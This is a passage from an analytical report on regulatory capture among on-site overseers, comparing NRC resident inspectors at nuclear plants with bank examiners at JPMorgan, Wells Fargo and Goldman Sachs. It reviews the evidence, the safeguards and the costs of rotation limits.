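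Some recent changes go in the opposite direction. In 2026 King proposed spending less time on reviews of boric acid corrosion, citing survey results and the industry's good performance. The new test for recording a problem also resembles a change the NRC made in the spring of 2000, when it limited its inspection reports to problems that were more than minor. The leakage at Davis-Besse was below the legal limit, so the NRC stopped discussing it in the reports, although the signs continued for almost two more years.

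### Safer plants, but no measure of the residents

American nuclear plants have become safer by several measures since the NRC introduced its present oversight process in 2000. King's paper gives these trends up to 2024:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Accident precursors per year | Down about 60% over the period |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns per year | About half as many since 2020 as in 2000–2004 |
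| Findings above Green per year | About 70% fewer in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |
| Performance indicators above Green per year | 86% fewer in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |

A precursor is an event or equipment failure that significantly raises the risk of damage to the reactor core. Some reactors closed during the period, but King found essentially the same trends after accounting for the closures. The number of shutdowns rose slightly near the end of the period.

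Precursors and shutdowns are more reliable measures than findings, because they depend little on how hard inspectors look. Findings can fall because plants are safer or because inspectors catch fewer problems. In 2020, for example, Green findings fell to their lowest number because the pandemic disrupted inspections, then rose again. Part of the fall in findings above Green came from a change in how the NRC rates security problems.

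None of these figures shows how much the residents contributed. Every operating plant had them throughout the period, so there are no plants without residents for comparison. Planned inspection hours also changed little overall between the start and end of the period. Meanwhile, owners modified their plants, improved maintenance and installed extra safety equipment. Residents may have prompted some of this work, but the national totals cannot be used to separate their influence from the owners' own interest in avoiding shutdowns.

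The NRC sends extra inspectors to plants that are already in trouble, so simply comparing plants that receive more inspection with those that receive less could make inspection look harmful.

Davis-Besse also shows that a plant's indicators can look good while its condition gets worse. The NRC's indicator for leaking cooling water would have turned White in 1999, but the agency was not yet using it. When the new process began in 2000, leakage was below half the legal limit, so the indicator stayed Green until workers found the hole.

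### JPMorgan and Wells Fargo

In two banking scandals, examiners also had warnings but did not follow them up. The first involved JPMorgan Chase, where the OCC had about 65 examiners on site. In 2012 an office that invested the bank's spare deposits lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the "London Whale".

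The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the office had exceeded its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In January the bank had adopted a new risk model that roughly halved the office's reported risk. The OCC received regular reports showing the breaches, but its examiners did not investigate them. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April, the examiners at first accepted the bank's assurances that nothing was wrong.

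The senators blamed JPMorgan for much of this. The bank had left the portfolio's results out of information it gave the OCC, and for a time it stopped sending the agency daily profit and loss figures for its investment bank. But the examiners had also been tolerant. In 2010 they told the office to document its investment decisions better. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure the bank complied.

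The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed, which supervised JPMorgan's parent company, had identified risks in the office's trading years before the losses. The New York Fed planned examinations but never carried them out, and did not discuss the plans with the OCC. It also lost much of its knowledge of the office when it reorganised its teams in 2011. The inspector general could not tell whether the planned examinations would have exposed the weaknesses.

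The OCC had examiners working inside Wells Fargo throughout the years when employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. When regulators fined the bank $185 million in September 2016, the bank estimated that there might be about two million such accounts. By then it had dismissed some 5,300 employees over five years for improper sales practices.

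The OCC's own review, published in April 2017, concluded that the agency had not acted in time or effectively. In January 2010 its examiner in charge had asked the head of Wells Fargo's branch business about 700 whistleblower complaints, many about employees manipulating the sales incentive scheme. She replied that the bank encouraged staff to complain and investigated what they reported. The reviewers found no evidence that examiners had then required the bank to find the cause or checked her explanation themselves.

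As at Davis-Besse, the firm offered a plausible explanation and the overseers trusted its process for dealing with problems. But the signs at Wells Fargo were easier to interpret, because an examiner did not need special training to see that 700 complaints about the same incentive scheme deserved a closer look. At Davis-Besse, a resident inspector needed to know some chemistry to see why the colour of the acid mattered.

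Supervisors also knew about serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank, which suggests that access to information is often not the main difficulty. But people studied these cases because something had gone wrong. Tarullo warns against condemning supervision as a whole based on a few case studies, and notes that the purpose of supervision is vague enough for critics to blame it for almost any bank failure.

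### What the studies of bank supervision measure

Economists have compared many banks to avoid relying on well-known failures. They look for cases where similar banks received different amounts of supervision for reasons unrelated to their risk.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by the New York Fed economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, compares banks of the same size in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors spent more hours on the largest banks in each of the 12 districts, even after allowing for the banks' size and complexity. A bank near the top of its district therefore tended to get more attention than a matched bank that ranked much lower in another. The higher-ranked banks had less risky loans and more stable results, and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or make lower profits.

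This is encouraging evidence for supervision, because it suggests that closer attention reduced risk without holding banks back. But the result depends on how well the economists matched the banks, since being a leading bank in a smaller district may affect behaviour in other ways, such as through local reputation.

In 2021 Kandrac and Schlusche published a study of savings institutions whose supervisor suddenly lost most of its staff. In 1983 the office that supervised these institutions in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move, and examinations became less frequent until the office could rebuild. The institutions it supervised then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed, at greater cost.

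The reason for the staff losses had nothing to do with how risky those institutions were, so this is unusually strong evidence that supervision matters. But the evidence comes from a period when Congress had just given savings institutions new freedom to make risky investments, and property in Texas was booming. A similar loss of staff might do less damage at a large modern bank with strict capital rules, or more if the bank's risks could grow faster.

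*Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) examines what happened after the OCC closed some of its field offices. The banks those offices had supervised began to borrow more relative to their capital, and their risk of failure rose compared with similar banks in the same area. The paper concludes that nearby offices help supervisors gather information in time. However, these were mostly smaller banks, which examiners visited from the field office, so the study shows a benefit from having examiners nearby, not from stationing them permanently inside a bank.

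Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used the Federal Reserve's records of how supervisors divided their hours between banks, and found that supervision significantly reduced banks' risk. After 2008 the Federal Reserve moved staff towards the largest banks. The researchers estimated that this increased average risk across all banks, because the smaller ones received less attention. The shift could still make sense if the failure of a very large bank would do far more harm.

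The closest evidence on the value of physical presence comes from Portugal. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Bonfim and colleagues, studies inspections in which supervisors went into banks to examine their loans. Afterwards, those banks were less likely to keep lending to firms that were too weak to repay. But the inspectors came for a limited time with a specific task, so the results may support thorough visits as much as a permanent team.

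These studies measure the effects of hours, staffing, distance and temporary inspections, but none compares a team working permanently inside a bank with an equally large and skilled team that follows the same bank from the regulator's office. The OCC's plan to move examiners out of the largest banks might have allowed such a comparison, but the agency abandoned it before most of the examiners had moved. At nuclear plants, the best opportunity for a similar comparison was between 1978 and 1981, when only some sites had residents. But the Three Mile Island accident happened during that period, and the reforms that followed would make it very hard to separate the residents' effect from that of the other changes.

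## Do on-site supervisors come to share the views of the firms they oversee?

At Davis-Besse, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, overseers had warning signs but accepted the firm's explanation. Cultural capture is one possible reason, but an examiner may also hope to work for the bank, need its help to understand its business, or have a boss who dislikes confrontation. These causes are hard to tell apart from outside because in each case the examiner pressed less hard than they could have. But they need different remedies, and only some of them have much to do with working on the firm's premises.

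### Why an overseer might go easy on a firm

The traditional theory of regulatory capture rests on regulators' self-interest. Large banks pay better than government agencies, and the industry offers many jobs. GAO calculated that the banks and thrifts supervised by the OCC employed 1.3 million people at the end of 2017. Beim (2014), a former investment banker who later taught at Columbia Business School, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of David O. Beim* that bright regulators in mid-career all have some hope of an offer from a firm they regulate.

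Cultural capture can happen without deliberate calculation. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, traces it to identity, status and relationships, and draws on experiments about each. People trust members of their own group more, even when they were put in it by chance. Trainee officers in the Swiss army, for example, showed more trust in members of their own platoon. People also defer to irrelevant status. In one experiment, researchers awarded stars to some players, supposedly for their answers in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered more money to those with stars.

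The evidence on relationships is the most relevant to resident overseers, because they meet the same managers every day. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues behind them, who could watch them work, but not when the two seldom shared shifts. Kwak, a law professor, concludes that people care most about the opinions of those who see them often.

Examiners may also be gentle with a bank because they need its staff to explain its business. In about 1980 Beim ran the investment banking department at Bankers Trust, which had begun to sell swaps, then a new kind of derivative. The New York Fed asked to send a team to learn about them. After Beim spent several hours explaining, the team still had only an elementary understanding compared with the bankers who worked with swaps full time. A bank must hand over data on request, but Beim thinks its staff will explain what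 the data mean only if the relationship is cooperative.

Agreeing with colleagues and bosses usually helps a supervisor who wants promotion. If the bosses are cautious, even a supervisor with no sympathy for the bank may drop a finding.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Cause | Where supervisors should be most lenient | Would moving their desks out of the firm help? |
|---|---|---|
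| Hope of a job | At firms that are hiring, among people who may soon leave | Very little |
| Shared outlook | Where contact is long and frequent, or backgrounds are similar | Yes, as far as daily contact is the cause |
| Need for information | On new and complicated business | Probably not, since they would still need the explanations |
| Pressure from superiors | Wherever the agency's leaders avoid conflict | No |

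Several causes can operate at once, and Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, accepts that nobody can usually prove cultural capture was the decisive one. Kwak called distinguishing it from ideology the hard part of writing about it. In the 1990s, while a customer in California was suing Citibank over late fees on her credit card, the OCC proposed a rule that classed such fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the OCC, and Citibank won. A captured regulator might well have written that rule, but so might an official who sincerely believed that freeing banks from 50 sets of state limits would make credit cheaper.

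### What supervisors told David Beim

The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim in 2009 what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Beim spent the summer working with eight of its senior vice presidents. They interviewed dozens of employees, according to ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and Beim could ask anyone anything. Everyone expected the 27-page report to stay secret, which probably made people franker. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis released it in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

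Beim's group found that supervisors were afraid to contradict their bosses, and that managers watered down findings to reach consensus. Many interviewees also thought their colleagues deferred too much to the banks and were slow to follow up problems. One manager said he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. Senior officers asked Beim to remove that remark, and he refused.

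Beim distinguishes between strong and weak forms of capture. In the strong form, companies want a regulation, perhaps because it keeps competitors out, and the regulator supplies it. In the weak form, companies dislike the rules and the regulator enforces them timidly. He told the senators that he had found a great deal of the weak form in New York but no evidence that the New York Fed had put banks' interests ahead of the public's.

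These interviews are good evidence that many supervisors thought the institution too timid, but weaker evidence of why, particularly just after a crisis, when people were looking for an explanation. The inquiry did allow a rough comparison of resident and visiting staff. In 2009 the New York Fed stationed "relationship managers" inside the banks, and they called in risk specialists from outside when they needed a detailed examination. The specialists often felt that the relationship managers acted as gatekeepers for their banks, and other examiners found the relationship managers too deferential to bank management. According to Bloomberg News, Beim's report also described in-house examiners who relied on good relations with bankers and often believed that a non-confrontational style helped.

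This fits the idea that working inside a bank makes examiners more lenient. But the two groups did different jobs and competed for control of examinations, so some of the criticism may have come from rivalry.

### Carmen Segarra's recordings

Beim had urged the New York Fed to hire experts who would speak up. In October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with rules, and placed her in its team at Goldman Sachs. It dismissed her less than seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on the recordings in September 2014.

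Many of the recordings concern a deal that Goldman made in January 2012 with Banco Santander, a Spanish bank under pressure to show that it had enough capital. Santander transferred shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would hold them for a few years and then return them. That reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team, said Goldman's fee was $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady". He wanted to challenge it, but the New York Fed's general counsel told him not to claim powers the regulator didn't have.

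Segarra found a clause in the deal that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of no objection from the New York Fed. When the team asked about it, a Goldman executive said the clause was there for the firm's own benefit, and the supervisors moved on. Afterwards, one examiner worried that pushing Goldman too hard would discourage it from disclosing such deals in future. The law required Goldman to answer questions, but the supervisors knew to ask about this deal only because Goldman had told them about it. His worry seems to reflect dependence on the firm for information more than friendship with its staff.

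The argument before Segarra's dismissal was about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. Federal Reserve guidance called for a firm-wide policy, and Segarra concluded that Goldman had none. The executive responsible for managing conflicts had told her that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. According to Segarra and another examiner, compliance specialists from the teams at other banks agreed with her conclusion. Then a colleague pointed out that the code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts.

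Silva asked Segarra to say instead that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically. She refused, though she said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. A week later he dismissed her, saying the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to substitute her own judgement for everyone else's.

Silva and Segarra both thought Goldman's arrangements were inadequate. Two compliance experts told ProPublica that the code of conduct did not meet the guidance. Silva had a reasonable point about wording, because Goldman could easily rebut a claim that it had no policy at all. But he could have let Segarra record her finding and then overruled it. Instead, he pressed her to withdraw it, so more senior officials might never learn that the team's specialist disagreed.

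The New York Fed (2014) rejected the allegations "categorically". It said that it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, that she had no previous experience as an examiner, and that senior team members had taken her concerns seriously. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and that Segarra had applied for jobs there three times without success. On the recordings she sometimes interrupts people, and some colleagues complained that she was abrasive. Her manager praised her hard work but advised her to sound less certain and to seek a consensus before using the word "definitely". Beim had criticised the New York Fed for similar caution and consensus-seeking.

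People outside the team also disagreed with Segarra's conclusion. The Washington Times (2014) reported that a committee including top banking regulators had overturned it, and that Dudley had told senators of a "lack of willingness to agree" with her.

Segarra sued the New York Fed and three of its officials in October 2013 under a law that protects whistleblowers at banking agencies. A district judge dismissed the case in April 2014. In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of her claims against the officials because the law covers individuals only if they are doing work for the FDIC, and these three were not. In a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), it agreed that her complaint against the New York Fed itself did not state a valid claim. Neither court decided whether her account was true, because at that stage of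 a case judges must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

The recordings are rare direct evidence of how supervisors talk among themselves. But they come from one team at one bank, and include only what Segarra chose to record and journalists chose to publish.

### What GAO's auditors found

GAO's auditors checked whether the agencies had safeguards that would make capture harder or help to reveal it, but did not try to identify captured examiners. In November 2017 GAO reported that the Federal Reserve Board had not finished its framework for managing risks to the organisation as a whole, which limited the Board's ability to control such risks, including capture, in its programme for the largest firms.

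For its 2019 review of the OCC, GAO interviewed 69 members of the large-bank staff and read the files of three examinations. Examination teams did not have to record the internal discussions behind important decisions, such as whether to issue a matter requiring attention, and they had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager had removed a finding to please a bank, a later reviewer might have found no trace of it. The OCC judged its own risk of capture only by the tone of its press coverage and how much examiners moved between banks.

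GAO made nine recommendations. The OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three, but GAO now counts seven as carried out. Since 2022, examiners have had to explain in writing why a proposed matter requiring attention did not appear in the final letter to the bank. GAO decided that this requirement, along with fuller rules on documentation and internal checks, addressed its concerns about missing discussions and deleted drafts. The OCC also improved its ethics records and began to consider employees' later jobs when assessing the risk of capture.

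Two recommendations were still open at GAO's last update, in October 2024. GAO wanted the OCC to track the informal recommendations that examiners make to banks. The OCC replied that these require no action from the bank and no follow-up by examiners. That is true, but it means an examiner who wanted to spare a bank might turn a real criticism into an informal recommendation. GAO also wanted the OCC to check for conflicts of interest when choosing people for an examination. The OCC objected that this would shift responsibility from the employee to the managers who assign staff. It later started a project to add information about conflicts to its staffing process, but the project was running late.

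The audits found weak safeguards against regulatory capture, but they did not show that capture had influenced supervisors' decisions. GAO warned that it could not generalise from its small samples of files and interviews.

GAO's remedies also conflict with Beim's findings. GAO recommends several layers of review so that no single examiner can favour a bank. Dudley (2014), in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*, made the same case for the Federal Reserve's national committee on the largest firms, where the New York Fed held only three of 16 seats. Beim had found that layers of review weakened examiners' findings, and he thought moving more authority to Washington was a mistake. Extra reviewers help when an examiner is too friendly with the bank, but timid reviewers do harm when the examiner is right. A written record of disagreement helps in both cases, so the OCC's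 new rule on dropped findings may be more useful than another layer of approval.

### Lenient ratings

State-chartered banks allow a cleaner test of leniency than interviews do. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank on a fixed schedule, so differences in their ratings cannot simply reflect one group having healthier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared these ratings and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors upgraded banks more often, which reversed some of the federal downgrades.

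A bank was more likely to end up in severe distress if its state supervisor had been relatively lenient with it.

By 2013, Agarwal and colleagues attributed the gap to how much supervisors cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption, including the hope of a job at a bank, as the cause. In an earlier version of the paper, they had given the banks' capture of state supervisors as part of the explanation.

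A supervisor may hesitate to downgrade a small town's main lender out of concern for its borrowers, which may be bad judgement but isn't obviously service to the bank. An agency with few specialists may give a generous rating because nobody saw the problem. Supervisors may also want to avoid the consequences of a downgrade, as OCC examiners did when they left a borderline bank as a "dirty 2". The federal rating is not necessarily the right one, although the later distress suggests that at least some of the states' leniency was a mistake.

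The study also covers a different kind of bank from those with dedicated teams. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as state banks with less than $10 billion in assets between 1996 and 2010. Examiners visited them every 12 or 18 months. Supervisors can evidently be lenient without working inside a bank all year, though the study cannot show whether working there all year would make them more lenient.

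### Jobs on the other side

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who also worked on the ratings study, used CVs posted online to follow bank regulators in and out of the private sector.

Economists found that more regulators left for jobs in the industry during periods of intense enforcement. This fits better with the explanation that banks mainly want people who understand the rules, because that knowledge is worth most when enforcement is strict. If banks were rewarding lenient regulators with jobs, more should leave when enforcement is weak.

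That result is only partly reassuring. If banks hire examiners for their knowledge of the rules, regulators have a reason to make the rules more complicated than they need to be. Banks may also complain about excessive supervision while paying well for the people who practised it. The totals don't show whether a particular examiner dropped a finding, and an examiner who hopes for a job may be lenient without ever getting one. Departures also rose in good times, when banks were hiring, so agencies tended to lose experienced people while risks were building up. That weakens supervision even if no examiner is trying to please a future employer.

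Individual cases are just as ambiguous. Silva left the New York Fed in 2013 for GE Capital, a large finance company, and Beim asked how he could not have had the possibility of such a job at the back of his mind. He may have, but GE Capital could equally have wanted someone who knew how supervisors think. Segarra was not lenient with Goldman, even though she had applied to work there several times.

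Kwak thinks the movement of staff between agencies and banks affects even regulators who never plan to leave. He notes that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. The officials who stayed were dealing with former colleagues, or with people whose careers resembled their own, and may have trusted them more for that reason.

### Resident inspectors

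Economists cannot repeat the ratings study at nuclear plants because no second safety agency alternates with the NRC. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983) examined the agency's policy of moving residents at least every five years. It recommended that the NRC assess inspectors' objectivity by other means, as some regional offices were already doing selectively. The recommendation is not evidence that inspectors had lost their objectivity. But until the NRC later wrote such methods into its policy, it evidently relied on relocation and had no consistent way to check.

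Davis-Besse is better documented, but it does not clearly show that the residents came to share the company's views. Long contact might explain why they trusted FirstEnergy to clean the reactor head, but their lack of training explains it at least as well, and visiting specialists missed the damage too. The most serious accusation of favouring the company was against headquarters staff, not the residents, and the commissioners rejected it.

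Close ties can also form away from the workplace. Kwak quotes a federal employee in Lake Charles, Louisiana, who said that almost all the inspectors of offshore oil platforms there had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and had grown up in the same towns as the crews. A resident inspector who settles near a nuclear plant may likewise make friends among its staff at school events or church, and would keep those friends if the NRC moved its office off the plant site.

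### Is residence itself the cause?

Kwak tells a story suggesting that working on site does affect supervisors' views. In 2010 a team preparing the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive introduced himself to someone he took for a member of the team. The person, who worked for the bank's regulator, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak connects the remark with the practice of stationing regulators on site, where they may come to see officials from Washington as the outsiders. It is only an anecdote, but it matches the complaints about relationship managers that Beim heard and the experiments on people who see each other often.

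Other evidence fits less well with the idea that working on site changes supervisors' views. A manager who noticed capture within three weeks was probably describing habits that others had already learned, not a gradual change in his own outlook. Silva had never been an examiner or worked in a team inside a bank before he took charge at Goldman, so years among bankers cannot explain his caution. He had been one of the eight officers who helped Beim, and had presumably read the warnings about deference. On the recordings, he at first wants to confront Goldman over Santander, but the New York Fed's own lawyer holds him back. The committee that rejected Segarra's finding also included regulators from outside the team.

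The effect of working on site is also hard to separate from the effect of long contact. A headquarters team that telephones the same managers every week for five years may grow just as sympathetic to them, while a resident who stays for a year may not. After 2009, the New York Fed brought in outside experts, reorganised its teams, encouraged examiners to speak up and had them spend less time at the banks. It made these changes together, so even if its supervisors became tougher, nobody could tell whether spending less time on site was the reason.

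Working inside a firm probably raises the risk of cultural capture, but the evidence does not show by how much, or that it would cause capture under leaders who welcomed disagreement. At the New York Fed, the evidence is stronger for pressure from superiors and dependence on the banks' explanations, and moving examiners back to headquarters would fix neither problem. Dudley told the senators that having examiners spend more time at headquarters promoted direct communication with senior managers, but that helps only if the managers want to hear bad news.

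## Which rules protect their independence, and what do the rules cost?

Most rules against capture limit an overseer's personal ties to the firm or the rewards the firm could offer. Fewer deal with an overseer's need for the firm's explanations, or with bosses who dislike conflict. The rules' largest drawback is probably the loss of experience when an inspector who has learned a plant has to leave it.

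### Meals, tickets and friendships

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant. The NRC discourages them from joining social activities that include plant employees, and they must tell their managers about any existing ties to the plant's staff or contractors. Older conduct rules, which GAO reprinted in its 1983 report, were more detailed. Inspectors could not go out to eat with plant staff, even if they paid separately, but could accept a TV dinner at the plant during an inspection. They also could not own shares in the companies they regulated, or look for a job with a company while representing the NRC in dealings with it.

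The rules on gifts and jobs address self-interest, and managers can enforce them because a breach is easy to define. The NRC once suspended a regional inspector for 30 days without pay for accepting free tickets from a utility employee, and barred him from inspecting that utility's plant. The limits on social contact address shared outlook, which is much harder to control because residents see most of the plant's staff at work, where the NRC wants them to talk to people. The suspension shows that the agency enforced its rule on gifts, but not whether avoiding social events such as barbecues keeps an inspector's judgement independent.

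With at least two residents at each plant, every inspector has a colleague who does not work for the owner. The NRC had wanted this since 1980 but at first lacked the money, according to Callan. A second resident may notice that the first has begun to make excuses for the plant. A second resident helps less when both lack the same knowledge, as at Davis-Besse in April 2000.

### How managers check objectivity

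The NRC defines objectivity as being free of both partiality and antagonism towards a plant. Its Manual Chapter 0102, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, requires managers to observe each inspector at work on site at least once a year, "if practicable", and to record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal. Managers ask whether the inspector independently checks what the owner says, gives the regional office a balanced account and interprets facts without bias. They also tour the plant, partly to compare its condition with what the inspector has told them.

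Residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting at another site. One resident told GAO in 1983 that these visits are valuable because an inspector judging whether a plant is clean needs to know how clean other plants are.

These checks are meant to guard against inspectors coming to share the plant staff's outlook. They depend on a supervisor who knows the plant mostly through the inspector's own reports and phone calls, so they are more likely to reveal open favouritism than a mistake that the inspector and supervisor both make, like the one at Davis-Besse.

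The checks could also add to the pressure from superiors that Beim found at the New York Fed. The criteria GAO reprinted listed supporting management's final decisions as a sign of an inspector's objectivity. The NRC now asks whether inspectors follow agency positions and avoid "personal interpretations and opinions". An agency needs its inspectors to apply the rules consistently, but an inspector who rightly disagrees with NRC managers might be judged less objective by this standard. Senior NRC managers must also ask the plant's managers for feedback on the agency's work. The plant's managers may complain because an inspector behaves badly or because the inspector asks hard questions.

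The checks have become lighter over the past two decades. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Reactor Facilities* (2005), managers had to accompany every inspector once a year, with no exception for when this was impractical. The residents' supervisors visited one of their sites every month, but now do so every quarter. The lighter version, issued in March 2025, was still current in late August 2026, according to the manual's table of contents (NRC, 2026).

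The NRC grades itself on "resident inspector objectivity through diverse experience", an indicator that appears to track inspectors' visits to other sites. It was red, the worst rating, for 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, plausibly attributed this to that year's government shutdown and expected a return to green in 2026. An indicator of this kind can only show whether inspectors made the visits, and the NRC publishes no measure of whether they stayed objective.

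### From three years to ten

The NRC has changed the limit on a resident's time at one site repeatedly.

| Date | Limit | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving |
| January 1984 | None | GAO's advice against mandatory moves |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at the plant and a larger pool of experienced staff |
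| 1997 | 7 years | Savings on moving costs |
| September 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

The limit is now ten years, and managers can approve exceptions. Older NRC publications, including the December 2022 background paper, still give it as seven.

When GAO studied the five-year rule in 1983, the NRC had not yet forced anyone to move, because it feared that many residents would resign. GAO wanted the agency to encourage moves without requiring them, and favoured other safeguards such as a new supervisor every three years, monthly visits from supervisors and assignments of about two weeks at other plants. The NRC had not found a significant problem with residents' objectivity. Canada's regulator had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and had not identified any loss of objectivity.

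This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because GAO described the NRC's methods of testing objectivity as limited, and an agency that cannot easily detect a problem will report few cases of it. The NRC nevertheless dropped the fixed limit, and GAO recorded its own recommendation as carried out. Four years later, the NRC returned to a five-year limit.

In his 1997 paper, Callan wrote that experience showed the five-year rule had helped maintain objectivity, but he gave no data for this. He also valued the fresh "set of eyes" that a new resident brings. By then the NRC was preparing to extend the limit to seven years, because suspending the required moves for two years would save $1.75 million. The budget proposal also suggested using the suspension as a pilot to find out whether longer stays were appropriate.

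In 2024 the NRC began to allow exceptions to the seven-year limit, but Chapter 0102 still applied the limit to everyone. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that this inconsistency could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by deleting the limit from Chapter 0102 and keeping the flexible version in the chapter that governs the inspection programme.

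The NRC then extended the limit from seven years to ten. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, supported the change because having to move every seven years made the posts hard to fill and keep filled. The staff assured the commissioners that the NRC had enough safeguards to detect any loss of objectivity from longer stays. Those safeguards presumably include the managers' checks, which are lighter than they were in 2005, and the visits by specialists, which the NRC has since cut. In their memorandum, the commissioners ordered a later review of the change's effect on recruitment and retention, but not on objectivity.

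NRC staff also compared their programme with those of other agencies and found that none was concerned about its employees' objectivity. The most similar agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons sites, had dropped its limits. An agency can evidently run a resident programme without a limit, but its lack of concern does not show that its inspectors stay independent.

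Limiting how long an inspector can stay at one site guarantees that someone new will eventually look at the plant. It should also reduce how much inspectors come to share the plant staff's outlook, if long contact is the cause. Nobody has measured how much independence residents lose in their sixth or ninth year. The NRC has lengthened the limit mainly to save money and keep staff, with little evidence about whether longer stays affect objectivity.

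### What a move costs

In 1983 the NRC estimated that a resident would lose about $7,700 on average by moving, because federal allowances did not cover the full cost. It asked Congress for the power to pay more, but the government's budget office and the agency that manages federal relocation objected to favouring one small group of employees. The NRC later offered bonuses of 10 to 25 per cent of salary to many staff who entered, left or moved within the programme, on top of a special pay scale. The agency's survey of departing residents also lists possible reasons for leaving that money does not always solve, including childcare, care of elderly relatives and not wanting to leave the area.

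The clearest sign that forced moves drive inspectors away comes from the programme's early years. In the year to November 1980, the NRC lost 17 per cent of its reactor operations inspectors, compared with 3.5 per cent the year before. Most were regional inspectors who had received, or expected, an order to move to a plant. Four former inspectors told GAO they had left rather than relocate. But these inspectors were refusing to become residents, so their departures do not show how many residents would quit if told to change plants.

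Turnover rose again in the 1990s. Callan reported that 11 per cent of residents left the programme in fiscal 1994 and 22 per cent in fiscal 1997. Of the 39 who left in 1997, 17 left the NRC altogether, and only one of those retired. Recent vacancies had attracted almost no applicants from inside the agency. The NRC often sent trainees to a site within six months of hiring them, and they had to finish qualifying on the job. Over the four years, about two thirds of those who left the programme took other jobs at the NRC, so the agency kept their general experience after they left the plants.

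The five-year limit cannot explain much of this turnover. In November 1997, the average resident had been at the current site for 1.4 years and the average senior resident for 2.1 years. If everyone stayed exactly five years and arrivals were evenly spread, the average would be 2.5 years. Many residents, especially junior ones, must have left well before the limit, often for a promotion. A longer limit does not keep those people, though it may attract applicants who dread a forced move.

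The NRC now tracks the problem with indicators described in its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024). Each region reports on turnover, residents' experience and the number of days a post lacks a permanent inspector, even if a temporary one is covering it. It also reports how often it had to readvertise a post for lack of qualified applicants, and how many residents have exceptions to the maximum stay or the four-year minimum.

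In 2025, seven resident offices were less than 90 per cent staffed. The NRC rated this yellow, although Aird noted that it was better than in previous years. The ten-year limit is very unlikely to have caused the improvement, because the commissioners approved it only that September.

The same memorandum addresses the burden on families more directly. Residents who finish a tour may normally telework full-time for up to three years, so they can change jobs without moving house immediately. If this works, the NRC could rotate its inspectors with much less disruption to their families, which would weaken the case for leaving them at one plant for ten years.

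### Time spent learning the plant

A resident who changes plants may need another one to two years to learn the new plant, because American plants differ in design and procedures. Some residents told GAO that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults they had at first noted separately, and that these patterns pointed to deeper problems. Residents need to recognize such patterns to catch a slow failure like the one at Davis-Besse, and the plant loses this skill when they leave.

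A handover preserves some of the knowledge. Under the NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025), the outgoing inspector should spend at least a week at the site with the newcomer, who has 60 days after arriving to complete a checklist. The newcomer reads two years of inspection reports, checks leakage trends and reviews open safety complaints. But two years of reports may not reveal a change as slow as the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

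A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. The table gives the share of a tour that a resident would spend learning the site.

| Length of tour | If learning takes one year | If learning takes two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 67% |
| 5 years | 20% | 40% |
| 7 years | 14% | 29% |
| 10 years | 10% | 20% |

These percentages come from arithmetic, not from data about real inspectors. If learning the site takes one year, extending a tour from five years to seven cuts the share of the tour spent learning by about 6 percentage points. Extending it from seven to ten cuts the share by about 4 more, so each extra year reduces it by less than the year before.

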